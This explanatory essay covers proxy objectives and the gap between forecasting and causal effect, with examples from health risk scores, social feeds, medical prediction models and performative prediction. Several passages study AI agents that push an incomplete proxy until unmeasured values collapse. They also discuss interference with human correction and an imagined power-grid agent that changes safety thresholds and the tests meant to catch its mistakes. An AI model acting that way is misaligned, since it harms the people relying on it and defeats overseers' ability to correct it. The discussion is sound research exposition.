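When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The analysis used past records, so it didn't measure how much patients' health would improve. A count of conditions is still a proxy, because it leaves out severity and doesn't identify who would benefit most from the extra help.

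Giving such a model more information can make the mismatch worse. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer offences, since police there catch a larger share of them, yet is more likely to be arrested again. If the area itself has little effect on offending, adding it to a model trained on arrests improves the forecast of arrests and worsens the forecast of crime. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that this happens under fairly general conditions. More information generally helps if the proxy differs from the truth only by independent noise.

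They then tested the idea on a synthetic version of the hospital data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released. One model predicted cost from 150 inputs. Another used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past spending and demographics. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases in the following year, and it enrolled more Black patients.

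### Ranking posts by engagement

Social media companies usually rank posts by how likely users are to click, share or like them. These actions are easy to measure, unlike whether users are glad they saw the post. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered study, compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first. Twitter's ranking amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse. Users also didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm picked for them.

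A separate experiment helps explain why an accurate engagement forecast would favour such posts. According to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), people who saw less toxic content spent about 9% less time per day on Facebook, and saw and clicked fewer ads. A combined engagement index for Facebook, Twitter and YouTube fell slightly, by 0.054 standard deviations. Some of the lost time went to other sites such as Reddit, so a company that removed toxic posts when its competitors did not would lose a little business to them.

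More recent research on X (formerly Twitter) also identifies the objective as the problem. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Ziv Epstein, as saying that the feed is optimized for engagement but types of engagement differ. The study found more posts designed to provoke anger in the feeds of people who identified as Democrats, for reasons still unclear.

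The obvious fix is to rank posts by what users say they want. When Milli and colleagues tried this, the feed contained less angry, partisan and hostile material, but it may also have reinforced echo chambers. The new objective was also incomplete, because it did not account for exposure to opposing views. Overall, the evidence covers what people see, how they say it makes them feel and how long they stay, so it gives weaker support to the claim that engagement ranking makes a country more divided.

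### When leaving something out does harm

Every objective leaves something out, usually with tolerable results. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when the results are not tolerable. In its model, people value several attributes of the world and want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. An agent gets a proxy objective that counts only some of these attributes and improves it as far as the resources allow.

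If the agent settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the agent could lower one further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

Suppose the true value is √a + √b, a and b share a budget of 10, and the proxy counts only a. The last column shows what happens if the true value is ln a + ln b instead.

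| a | b | √a + √b | ln a + ln b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.2 | unlimited loss |

At first the agent uses spare resources, so a rises without reducing b. Once a reaches 8, the spare resources are used up, and each further unit of a reduces b by one unit. Someone watching only the proxy would see steady progress throughout.

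With square roots, the final value of 3.2 is well below the maximum of 4.5, reached at a = b = 5. But it's better than the starting value of 2.8, so the owner gains even though the agent's objective is badly incomplete. Had the owner started at a = b = 5, every change the agent made would have left the owner worse off.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two conditions together lead to disaster. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. This fails if the true value is a + b, because trading one for the other leaves the total unchanged. It holds in many cases with diminishing returns, where each extra unit of an attribute is worth less than the last. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. With square roots, the omitted attribute b stops at zero and the result is tolerable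 to the owner, whereas with logarithms the owner can't do without b. Under the first condition, however bad an outcome one names, fully optimizing the proxy will produce one at least as bad if the omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The model also applies to a content feed. Its designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of their levels can add up to at most 100. If the first two start at 1 and the last two at 7, the total starts at 16. An agent that optimizes only revenue and engagement quality can first raise the total to 20, when all four are at 5, so a trial that ended early would look like a success. If the agent continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, the total falls to 14.1.

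### How much a safe objective has to specify

Marklund and colleagues asked how much information an objective must contain to be safe for an extremely capable agent to pursue. They compare two agents that know nothing about what people want. The first is a robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there. The second is highly competent but pursues a random objective, so it rearranges the world into something people would find worthless. They call the value of the best ignorant policy the *contemporary value*, and the value of competently pursuing the best ignorant objective the *primordial value*. They count anything below a chosen threshold between these two values as catastrophic.

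Their main theorem states that an objective which keeps the agent above the threshold must carry at least

(1/p) × D(V†, v)

bits of information about people's true preferences. Here V† is the threshold, and v is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V† and v. The remaining term, p, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face and taken for the most attainable outcome.

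The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so the objective must work like a contingency plan that ranks a safe outcome first among whichever ones turn out to be attainable. Such a plan needs about 1/p entries, and D reflects the information required for each entry.

With V† = 0.5, v = 0.001 and p at one in a million, D is about 4 bits and the total is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. A choice between two options provides at most one bit, so training an objective on such choices would take at least 4 million human judgments, which is a lot but not impossible.

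Marklund and colleagues consider much larger numbers. For their coding agent, outcomes are entire future histories of prompts, data and logs. Each history might take terabytes to describe, and the plan might need millions or billions of them. But D grows only logarithmically as safe outcomes become rarer. Lowering v from 0.001 to 0.000001 raises D from 4 bits to 9. D could reach terabytes only if almost every conceivable history were unsafe, perhaps because most are meaningless noise. In that case, a short description could rule out most of the unsafe ones at once.

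The theorem excludes such descriptions because it assumes that each outcome's value is independent of every other's, so learning that one blackout is bad provides no information about whether another would be. It also assumes that the attainable outcomes are unrelated to people's preferences and that the agent finds the best policy for its objective. Finally, it assumes that the objective is fixed in advance and scores only outcomes, not how the agent reached them.

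A second theorem relaxes the independence assumption by allowing known groups of outcomes that share the same value. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the chance of attaining some outcome in a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps, but they assume that all the outcomes in a group are equally attainable. That seems wrong for a group such as "the grid runs safely all year", which a capable agent could almost always achieve somehow. If p is close to 1 for that group, the bound falls to about 4 bits. Four bits might not be enough, but the theorem would no longer give a reason to think that specifying a safe objective is hard.

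The model's account of capability is more convincing. The untrained robot is safe because it can't do much, and the same bad objective becomes dangerous only when an agent can find and carry out extreme plans. A third theorem shows that, under a mild condition, even a tiny amount of information about preferences can be useful if a KL penalty limits the agent's optimization enough, keeping it close to the best policies that use no such information. The theorem proves that a suitable objective and limit exist, but it doesn't show how to find them or guarantee more than a tiny gain.

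*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, by the same researchers (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), replaces the ignorant policy with a more natural comparison, the value if nobody deployed the agent, which it calls the *baseline value*. The lower reference point is the *orthogonal value*, the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. If the baseline is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0, a robot that breaks a vase might leave the world at 99.9, while an agent that leaves it at 10 has undone 90% of what people had. By this standard, pushing a to 10 in the square-root example isn't even harmful, because 3.2 is above the 2.8 the owner had without the agent.

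The follow-up also casts some doubt on the earlier assumption that attainable outcomes are unrelated to preferences, because people have long arranged the world to suit themselves and evolved to need the oxygen that Earth has.

### Working with an imperfect objective

Limiting optimization would solve the problem in the square-root example, where the agent should stop at a = 8. But an owner who measures only a cannot know this, because the step from 8 to 9 looks the same as the step from 7 to 8. Holding b fixed would also work. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an agent that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged can safely maximize a suitable proxy, though they acknowledge that protecting a large and unknown set of attributes is hard.

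How strict a limit should be depends on how bad the outcomes not covered by the objective could be. Aouad and colleagues note that their model of preference data is close to Marklund and colleagues', but an ideal proxy leads to a plateau in their model rather than a catastrophe. This is because Aouad and colleagues assume that a response missing from the data is, on average, as good as the original model's usual output, while Marklund and colleagues assume that an arbitrary outcome is far worse than doing nothing useful. The first assumption suits an assistant choosing among its own ordinary answers, but the second is closer to the truth for an agent that can rewrite a power grid's safety code.

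Another approach is to make the agent uncertain about its objective. Suppose it gives b a probability q of mattering as much as a, and so maximizes √a + q√b. With q = 50%, it chooses a = 8 and b = 2, for a true value of 4.2. With q = 10%, it chooses a = 9.9 and b = 0.1, and the true value falls to 3.5. Uncertainty helps a good deal if someone has thought of b and given it a substantial probability. If nobody has thought of b, q is zero and the agent behaves as if it were certain that b doesn't matter. An uncertain agent can also ask about its objective, which Marklund and colleagues list among the advantages of updating the objective while the agent works.

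Human correction has the strongest theoretical support of these remedies. At a = 8 and b = 2, a little more b is worth twice as much as the same amount of a, so the owner should tell the agent to raise b. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates like this can keep improving the true value, provided that the agent doesn't change the world too much between updates and never reduces an omitted attribute without gaining something the proxy counts. If the agent might reduce one for no such gain, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. The owner must also be able to see b, and the agent must not interfere with the updates. The health score did not interfere with updates, but it still went uncorrected until researchers linked its scores to medical records.

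Finally, a rough objective may be good enough. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most published examples of agents exploiting a flawed objective are harmless, and that developers can usually patch the flaw once they notice it. Even the health score, trained on the wrong target, gave nearly two thirds of the improvement over random selection that the better target did. Choosing about 3% of patients at random would have covered about 3% of all active chronic conditions, while the model trained on total cost covered 10.5% and the one trained on chronic conditions covered 14.8%. But the shortfall fell heavily on Black patients, which the overall figures don't show.

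The harm the score could cause was also bounded, because it only ranked patients for a limited number of places. The imagined power-grid agent can change the safety thresholds and the tests meant to catch its mistakes, so a roughly correct objective offers far less protection.

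## Forecasting an outcome versus knowing what an action does

A hospital could forecast patients' health accurately and still send nurses to the wrong people. The patients with the worst forecasts might be very ill next year whatever anyone does, while slightly healthier patients would stay out of hospital if a nurse phoned them every week. The hospital needs to estimate how much a nurse would help each patient, which the health forecast doesn't measure.

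Statisticians write P(Y | D = d) for the probability of an outcome Y in cases where someone chose action d, and P(Y | do(D = d)) for the probability of Y if someone imposed action d on every case, whatever the reasons for or against it. A model trained on past records estimates the first probability, but choosing an action requires the second.

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with severe pneumonia and 100 with mild pneumonia. Intensive care halves the risk of death in both groups, from 40% to 20% in severe cases and from 4% to 2% in mild ones. Doctors send 90 of the severe cases and 10 of the mild ones to intensive care.

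| Care | Deaths among patients who received it | Deaths if all 200 received it |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 18.2% | 11% |
| Ordinary ward | 7.6% | 22% |

In the records, patients in intensive care die more than twice as often as those in the ordinary ward, even though intensive care halves the death rate. Software that sent every patient to the place with the lower recorded death rate would use only the ordinary ward, and deaths would rise from about 26 in 200 to 44. Severity is a *confounder*, a factor that influences both the action and the outcome.

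### The pneumonia patients who looked safe

In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how one of these models, a system of readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

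The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Asthma made the disease more dangerous but also led to better care, and the records showed only the combined result. If 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 25% would die at home, a forecast of 5% is accurate as long as the hospital keeps admitting them. Under a policy of sending low-risk patients home, they would lose that care and 25% would die.

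The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. The *AUC* (area under the curve) is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The researchers still decided not to use the networks on real patients. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem but couldn't see what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received unusually aggressive care, for example, the networks might have recommended sending them home.

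Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable kind of model on 14,199 patients from the project. Asthma again appeared protective in the model, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that patients with these other two conditions also received earlier or more aggressive care. An expert can delete such a term or reverse its sign, but someone first has to recognize that the pattern is misleading. The corrected number also has to come from outside the records, because they contain little evidence of how asthma patients fare without intensive care.

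Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the original model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before it guides treatment. An insurer wants to know how patients will do under the care they normally get, and the model forecasts that.

### A harmful model that looks more accurate

Checking a model's accuracy in use can mislead a hospital about whether it has made such a mistake, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their main example, a hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because the side effects are unpleasant. It keeps the treatment for those likely to live longest, and trains a model to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so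 they lose the treatment, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

Suppose a hospital used to give radiotherapy to all its tumour patients, 100 with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. Of the patients with slow tumours, 60% survived, compared with 40% of those with fast tumours. Radiotherapy does nothing for slow tumours, but without it only 20% of patients with fast tumours survive.

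| Policy | Survival, slow tumours | Survival, fast tumours | Overall survival | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow tumours | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.71 |
| Treat only fast tumours | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |

Because the model gives only two different forecasts, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the higher forecast and the share of patients who died who had the lower one. Under the old policy, 60 of the 100 survivors had slow tumours and 60 of the 100 who died had fast ones, so the AUC was 0.60. Under the new policy, 60 of the 80 survivors have slow tumours (75%) and 80 of the 120 who die have fast ones (67%), so the AUC rises to 0.71. The model looks better because the 20 additional deaths were all in the group that already had the lower forecast. The opposite policy would have left the AUC at 0.60, even though it would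 have spared half the patients the side effects without causing any more deaths.

The general results cover one treatment, one yes-or-no outcome and one yes-or-no feature of the patient. In the past, doctors treated either everyone or no one. The new policy treats only patients whose forecast probability of the outcome is above a cutoff. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call the model *harmful* to a group if the group's outcomes become worse than under the old policy, and *self-fulfilling* if the AUC stays the same or rises. They prove two main propositions:

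1. If the treatment never makes the forecast outcome less likely in either group, the model is self-fulfilling. If it makes the outcome less likely in both groups, the model is not.
2. The model harms a group exactly when the new policy withdraws a treatment that was helping that group or introduces one that hurts it.

Neither condition involves the model's accuracy on past data, so a model can pass every test on old records and still do harm. Suppose the model predicts survival, the treatment helps everybody, and doctors who used to treat all patients now treat only those with good prospects. By the first proposition, the AUC won't fall. By the second, patients with poor prospects will do worse.

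A model's accuracy can also fall because using it helps patients. Suppose a model sorts patients into two groups of equal size, with ten-year heart attack risks of 30% and 10% when no one takes a heart drug. Doctors then start giving the drug to the high-risk group, and its risk falls to 15%. The share of all patients who have a heart attack falls from 20% to 12.5%, but the model's AUC also falls, from 0.66 to 0.56, because the two groups' risks are now closer together. A hospital that withdrew the model for poor accuracy would lose the reduction in heart attacks.

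In this simple setting, someone who knows the old policy can tell whether the model helped by checking whether the AUC rose or fell. Treatment changes for only one of the two groups, so if the gap between them widens, either the group with good prospects has improved or the other group has got worse.

| New policy | Old policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat those likely to do well | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
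| Treat those likely to do well | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat those at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat those at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

In simulations, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. Real hospitals are more complicated than this analysis assumes, since doctors rarely treat everyone or no one, and forecasts rarely take just two values. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend using the table only to work out afterwards whether a model nobody had tested properly did harm.

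### When calibration doesn't change

A model is *calibrated* if, among patients with a forecast of 40%, about 40% have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model which was calibrated on past data stays calibrated in use only if, for each group, either the treatment didn't change or the treatment has no effect on the outcome. The reason is that the change in a group's outcome rate equals

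(change in the share treated) × (effect of the treatment).

If the forecasts still match the outcomes, this product must be zero. In the radiotherapy case, forecast survival for fast tumours is 40% but actual survival is now 20%, so a calibration check would find a mismatch. It would also find one in the heart-drug case, where the forecast was 30% and the new rate is 15%. The check detects a change, but someone still has to work out whether the change was good.

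Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, but the theorem establishes only that the model did not change the outcome it predicts. Such a model can still be useful if anything besides that outcome matters. For example, treating only the fast tumours leaves every survival rate as it was, so the model remains perfectly calibrated, yet 100 patients avoid pointless radiotherapy.

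Monitoring should therefore track patient outcomes and who gets treated, as well as accuracy. In their 2025 version, van Amsterdam and colleagues find that guidance from the US and European medicines regulators focuses mostly on predictive performance. Comparing death rates before and after deployment is better but still unreliable, because other policies may have changed at the same time. They recommend a trial that gives the model to a random subset of caregivers.

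Individual records may not show that a forecast has fulfilled itself. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies a form of ECMO (a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body) to patients with a forecast survival below 10%. Stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure might fall below that threshold and die more often because they don't get ECMO. If ECMO improved enough to save them, the hospital would never find out. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that a forecast can fulfil itself even when it doesn't change the outcome. A patient who would have died anyway may die because doctors stopped treatment, and the death then looks like evidence that stopping was right.

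*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. The second idea works only if there are enough such patients and doctors didn't choose them for reasons missing from the records.

### What it takes to estimate an effect

Each patient has two *potential outcomes*: Y(1), what happens with treatment, and Y(0), what happens without it. The average effect for patients with features x is

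E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

No record shows the same patient's outcome both with and without treatment, so the missing outcome has to be estimated from other patients. The most reliable way to make the comparison fair is to assign treatment at random. Random assignment doesn't depend on how ill anyone is, so the treated and untreated groups differ only by chance before treatment.

Without randomization, two conditions can make it possible to estimate an action's effect. The first is that the data include every confounder. In the pneumonia example, comparing patients of similar severity gives death rates of 20% against 40% for severe cases and 2% against 4% for mild ones. Averaging over all patients then gives the correct 11% and 22%. If the hospital hadn't recorded severity, adding more patients would have made the estimate more precise but still wrong. Liu and colleagues mention a judge's impression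 of a defendant's demeanour as an example of an influence that is seldom recorded.

The second condition is *overlap*, which means that every kind of patient must have some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated. The radiotherapy hospital had treated everyone, so its records had no examples of what happens to a fast tumour without radiotherapy, and no model trained on them could have predicted the harm. Doctors could have foreseen it only from research done elsewhere. Researchers can check the data for overlap, at least for recorded features, but they can't use the data to prove that no confounder is missing.

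Estimates of effects also depend on assumptions about what counts as a treatment and whom it affects. One assumption is that one person's treatment does not change another's outcome, which may be false if job training moves one applicant ahead of another in the same hiring queue.

Even when all this holds, effects are harder to estimate than risks. With 1,000 patients and a risk of about 20%, the standard error of the estimated risk is 1.3 percentage points. If half of them received a treatment, the standard error of the estimated effect is about 2.5 points, and the effect may be no larger than that. Estimating separate effects for different kinds of patients splits the data further.

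### When a forecast is enough

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, argue that many important decisions are like carrying an umbrella, which needs only a forecast. Their contrasting case is a policymaker in a drought who is thinking of paying for a rain dance, and has to know whether dancing causes rain. In general, the change in payoff from an action is

(direct effect of the action, given Y) + (effect of Y on the payoff) × (effect of the action on Y),

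where Y is the outcome, here rain. A forecast of Y is enough when the last factor is zero and the direct effect is known. For a rain dance the direct effect is zero, and everything depends on the last factor.

A practical test is whether someone could use past records to calculate the payoff of every action, including those nobody took. This is possible with rainfall records when deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but not with patient records when choosing a drug. The umbrella decision still relies on causal knowledge, but people know that umbrellas keep rain off before they look at any data.

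Kleinberg and colleagues use hip and knee replacement as a real example. Recovery is slow and painful, so an operation on someone who dies within the year is mostly wasted. Using data from 98,090 Medicare patients, they trained a model to predict death between one and twelve months after surgery. They left out deaths in the first month because the operation might have caused them. Among the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk, 24% died in that period, compared with 4.2% of all patients. Giving those operations to eligible people at moderate risk instead would avoid about 10,500 futile operations a year across Medicare, but it would also delay surgery for about 38,500 high-risk patients who would have lived.

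In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues reply that pure umbrella problems are rare and that surgery isn't one. The model assumes that all patients with the same risk of death would benefit equally, though some recover faster than others and some survive with serious complications. Kleinberg and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, finding that signs of greater need, such as doctor visits for joint pain, didn't vary significantly with predicted risk. This is indirect evidence about benefit, and it is little help in judging any one patient. The forecast is a good reason not to operate on someone very likely to die within months, but it gives no way to choose between two patients who will both live.

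Even when an action changes the outcome, predicted risk can be a good guide to the size of the change. If a drug prevents a third of heart attacks in every kind of patient, it lowers a 30% risk by 10 points and a 6% risk by 2, so treating the highest-risk patients first also treats those who benefit most. If it instead prevented a tenth of heart attacks in the higher-risk group and two thirds in the lower-risk group, the reductions would be 3 and 4 points, and the lower-risk patients would benefit more.

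Medical guidelines often rely on this sort of reasoning. In *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) cite one that suggests considering a preventive drug when a woman's five-year risk of invasive breast cancer exceeds 1.66%. They point out that the best cutoff can differ between patients, while guidelines commonly use the same one for everyone.

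Choosing people by predicted outcome can even work better in practice than choosing them by estimated effect, because outcomes are easier to estimate. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) reports that choosing by predicted outcome has worked in several studies, and may do as well as choosing by estimated effect when effects are small and closely related to outcomes. It has done badly in campaigns to keep customers, where contacting some people makes them more likely to leave.

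A choice between several actions is harder. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) studies cases where an outcome depends on several hidden conditions and each action fixes one of them. Suppose students stay in college only if they have both enough time and enough calculus, and a quarter of students lack each one, independently of the other. Of every 100 students, about 56 have both, 19 lack only time, 19 lack only calculus and 6 lack both. A perfect forecast of dropping out identifies 44 students, and tutoring them all in calculus keeps the 19 who lack only calculus in college. A calculus test identifies 25 students, and tutoring them keeps the same 19 in college. The test predicts dropping out less well, but it achieves the same result with 19 fewer students tutored, because it measures something that tutoring can change. In the paper's model, a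 forecast of the outcome is the best thing to measure only when one action is decisive for everyone.

### Risk scores in public services

Public agencies often use an existing risk score to decide who gets help. An American programme for the unemployed predicts how long each person will claim benefits, and requires those with the highest scores to attend employment and training services. Liu and colleagues discuss a 2003 evaluation by Black and others, whose model predicted claims better than earlier models. The predicted length of a claim was largely unrelated to how much the services helped, so forecasting it more accurately wouldn't have improved the choice of whom to send.

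For a time, Cook County, Illinois, recommended supervised release, which there means electronic monitoring, for defendants whose predicted risk of missing court or committing a new crime was above a cutoff. Liu and colleagues estimate that supervision reduced missed court dates somewhat more among riskier defendants, which supports using risk to decide whom to supervise. But the estimated reduction was larger for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black or white Hispanic defendants at similar risk. Using the same cutoff for everyone therefore puts some people under surveillance for less benefit than others. Because these estimates come from past decisions rather than a trial, Liu and colleagues warn against drawing firm policy conclusions.

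A risk score can also narrow the choice of actions. A forecast that a defendant will miss court suggests detention or supervision, but Wang and colleagues cite research in which reminding people of their court dates reduced missed appearances. If a county introduces reminders, a model trained on older records will overestimate the risk. Forecasting what would happen under a stated action, such as release with a reminder, avoids this problem if the data can identify the outcome under that action.

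In Los Angeles County, researchers have used records from several public services to predict who is about to become homeless, so that the county can offer those people money. Liu and colleagues consider this close to an umbrella problem if the money is so effective that differences between recipients hardly matter. The county still has to find out whether the money is that effective, which is a causal question, but it only has to do so once rather than for each person.

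The results for education are mixed. An observational study of Wisconsin's dropout warning system suggested little or no effect on students. At Georgia State University, a six-year randomized trial found that a data-guided advising programme raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. The trial tested the predictions and the advice together, so it doesn't show how much the predictions contributed.

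An agency may also choose to help the people at greatest risk, even when others would gain more, because it thinks those at greatest risk have the strongest claim to its help. Liu and colleagues accept this as a reason for using risk scores, but argue that agencies should defend it as a moral choice and not assume it is also the most efficient one. In the unemployment programme, the people at greatest risk were different from those who would gain the most.

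## When decisions change the data the model learns from

An employment agency that sends high-risk jobseekers to training changes the records it will use to build its next risk model. If the training works, people who looked likely to stay unemployed find jobs quickly. A model fitted to the new records will then give similar people low risk scores, and the agency may stop offering them the training.

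A model can affect the data it learns from through three loops. In the *response loop*, people and markets react to the prediction and change what happens, as when drivers avoid a road because an app forecasts a jam. In the *recording loop*, the decision determines which outcomes an organization sees, so a lender never finds out how refused applicants would have repaid. This can distort the data even if nothing in the world has changed. In the *retraining loop*, the organization fits its next model to data that the current one helped produce, so the effects of the other two loops can build up from model to model.

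### A forecast that moves its own target

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the formal theory of the response loop to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues, which introduced performative prediction to machine learning. The term "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where saying "I promise" is performative because it makes a promise instead of describing one.

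Suppose a local news site publishes the probability θ that the town's petrol stations will run dry this week. Drivers who see a high forecast fill up early, so the chance of a shortage is 0.3 + 0.5θ. With no forecast, drivers behave as if θ were zero, and the stations run dry in 30% of weeks. The site starts by publishing 0, watches for long enough to measure how often shortages happen, publishes that rate instead, and repeats:

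0 → 0.3 → 0.45 → 0.525 → 0.5625 → …

Each round halves the distance to 0.6. That is the *fixed point*, where a forecast of 60% leads to shortages in 60% of weeks.

The general theory describes the public's reaction by a *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data once a model with parameters θ is in use. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data it brings about:

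PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ),

where z is a data point and ℓ is the loss. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that this one brings about, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, which means comparing each model on its own data. Checking stability takes only the data from the model in use. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that certifying an optimum is much harder, because it depends on how the world would have reacted to every other model.

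Retraining is sure to converge to a stable model if

ε < μ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity, the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The strong convexity μ measures how sharply the loss curves around the best model, and the smoothness β measures how much a shift in the data can change the slope of the loss. A sharply curved loss helps because a small shift in the data then moves the best model only slightly. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/μ. For squared error, μ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. The petrol forecast has a sensitivity of 0.5, and its error halves each round, matching this bound.

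If the influence coefficient is 1.2 instead of 0.5, the forecasts are 0, 0.3, 0.66 and then 1, where they stop because a probability can't exceed 1. The site ends up forecasting a shortage every week, and a shortage occurs every week.

The starting forecast can also determine the outcome. Suppose a forecast of θ makes the chance of a shortage 1.2θ − 0.1, kept between 0 and 1. A forecast of 0.5 is a fixed point, but retraining moves nearby forecasts away from it. A forecast that starts at 0.55 reaches 1 after 13 rounds, and one that starts at 0.45 reaches 0. Both final forecasts are perfectly accurate, even though the two towns initially differed only in the first forecast the site published.

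Some forecasts make the event they predict less likely. Suppose the chance of a jam is 1.1 − 1.2θ, again kept between 0 and 1, where θ is the published forecast. A site that starts at 0.55 and updates each forecast to match the resulting chance publishes 0.44, then 0.57, then 0.41, and the swings keep growing. Eventually it alternates between forecasting a certain jam, which keeps everyone away, and forecasting a clear road, which causes a jam.

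### Stable at a bad outcome

The petrol site's 60% forecast is accurate and stable, but shortages are twice as common as before the site published anything. Accuracy checks wouldn't reveal this increase, just as they failed to reveal the harm done by the self-fulfilling radiotherapy model. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) notes that the original performative framework doesn't cover the case where nobody deploys a model, so it can't express whether deployment helped.

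Minimizing performative risk would make the shortages worse.

| Published forecast | Chance of a shortage | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.20 |

The performatively optimal forecast is 1. It is wrong by 20 percentage points, but it makes shortages so common that they are easier to predict. Training a predictor on this loss would therefore favour forecasts that send drivers to the pumps. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) identifies the underlying difficulty, which is that a loss in this setting can reward both accurate forecasts and favourable outcomes, yet the original framework fixes a single loss in advance. The site would need a separate term for the harm caused by shortages. Even then, the forecast with the lowest loss might be a false 0, which would keep shortages down only until drivers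 stopped believing it.

Retraining can also miss a better outcome when people respond gradually. *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (He, Bolognani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a political party that keeps adjusting its positions to match the latest polls, while those positions slowly change what voters think. The party adapts to current opinion but ignores how its own campaigning will change that opinion over time. The paper's algorithm adds an adjustment for this long-run effect, which requires an estimate of how strongly voters respond.

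### House prices that follow the estimate

Apart from its home purchases, Zillow publishes the Zestimate, its estimate of a home's price, for most US homes. Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Interactions*, measured how much these estimates influence prices. They collected data on about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021, and analysed 39,407 that came up for sale.

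A correlation between Zestimates and asking prices would not prove that Zestimates affect asking prices, since a new kitchen could raise both. The researchers therefore used the estimated values of comparable homes in other neighbourhoods, which Zillow's algorithm took into account but rarely displayed. Sellers were unlikely to know about these homes, so the researchers assumed that the homes' estimated values affected the asking price only through the Zestimate. On that assumption, a 1% higher Zestimate raised the asking price by 0.66%.

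Zillow updates its estimate of a home's value as soon as the home is listed, and the new estimate follows the asking price closely. Among homes with the same asking price, a 1% higher updated estimate raised the sale price by 0.26% and shortened the wait for a buyer by 3.9%.

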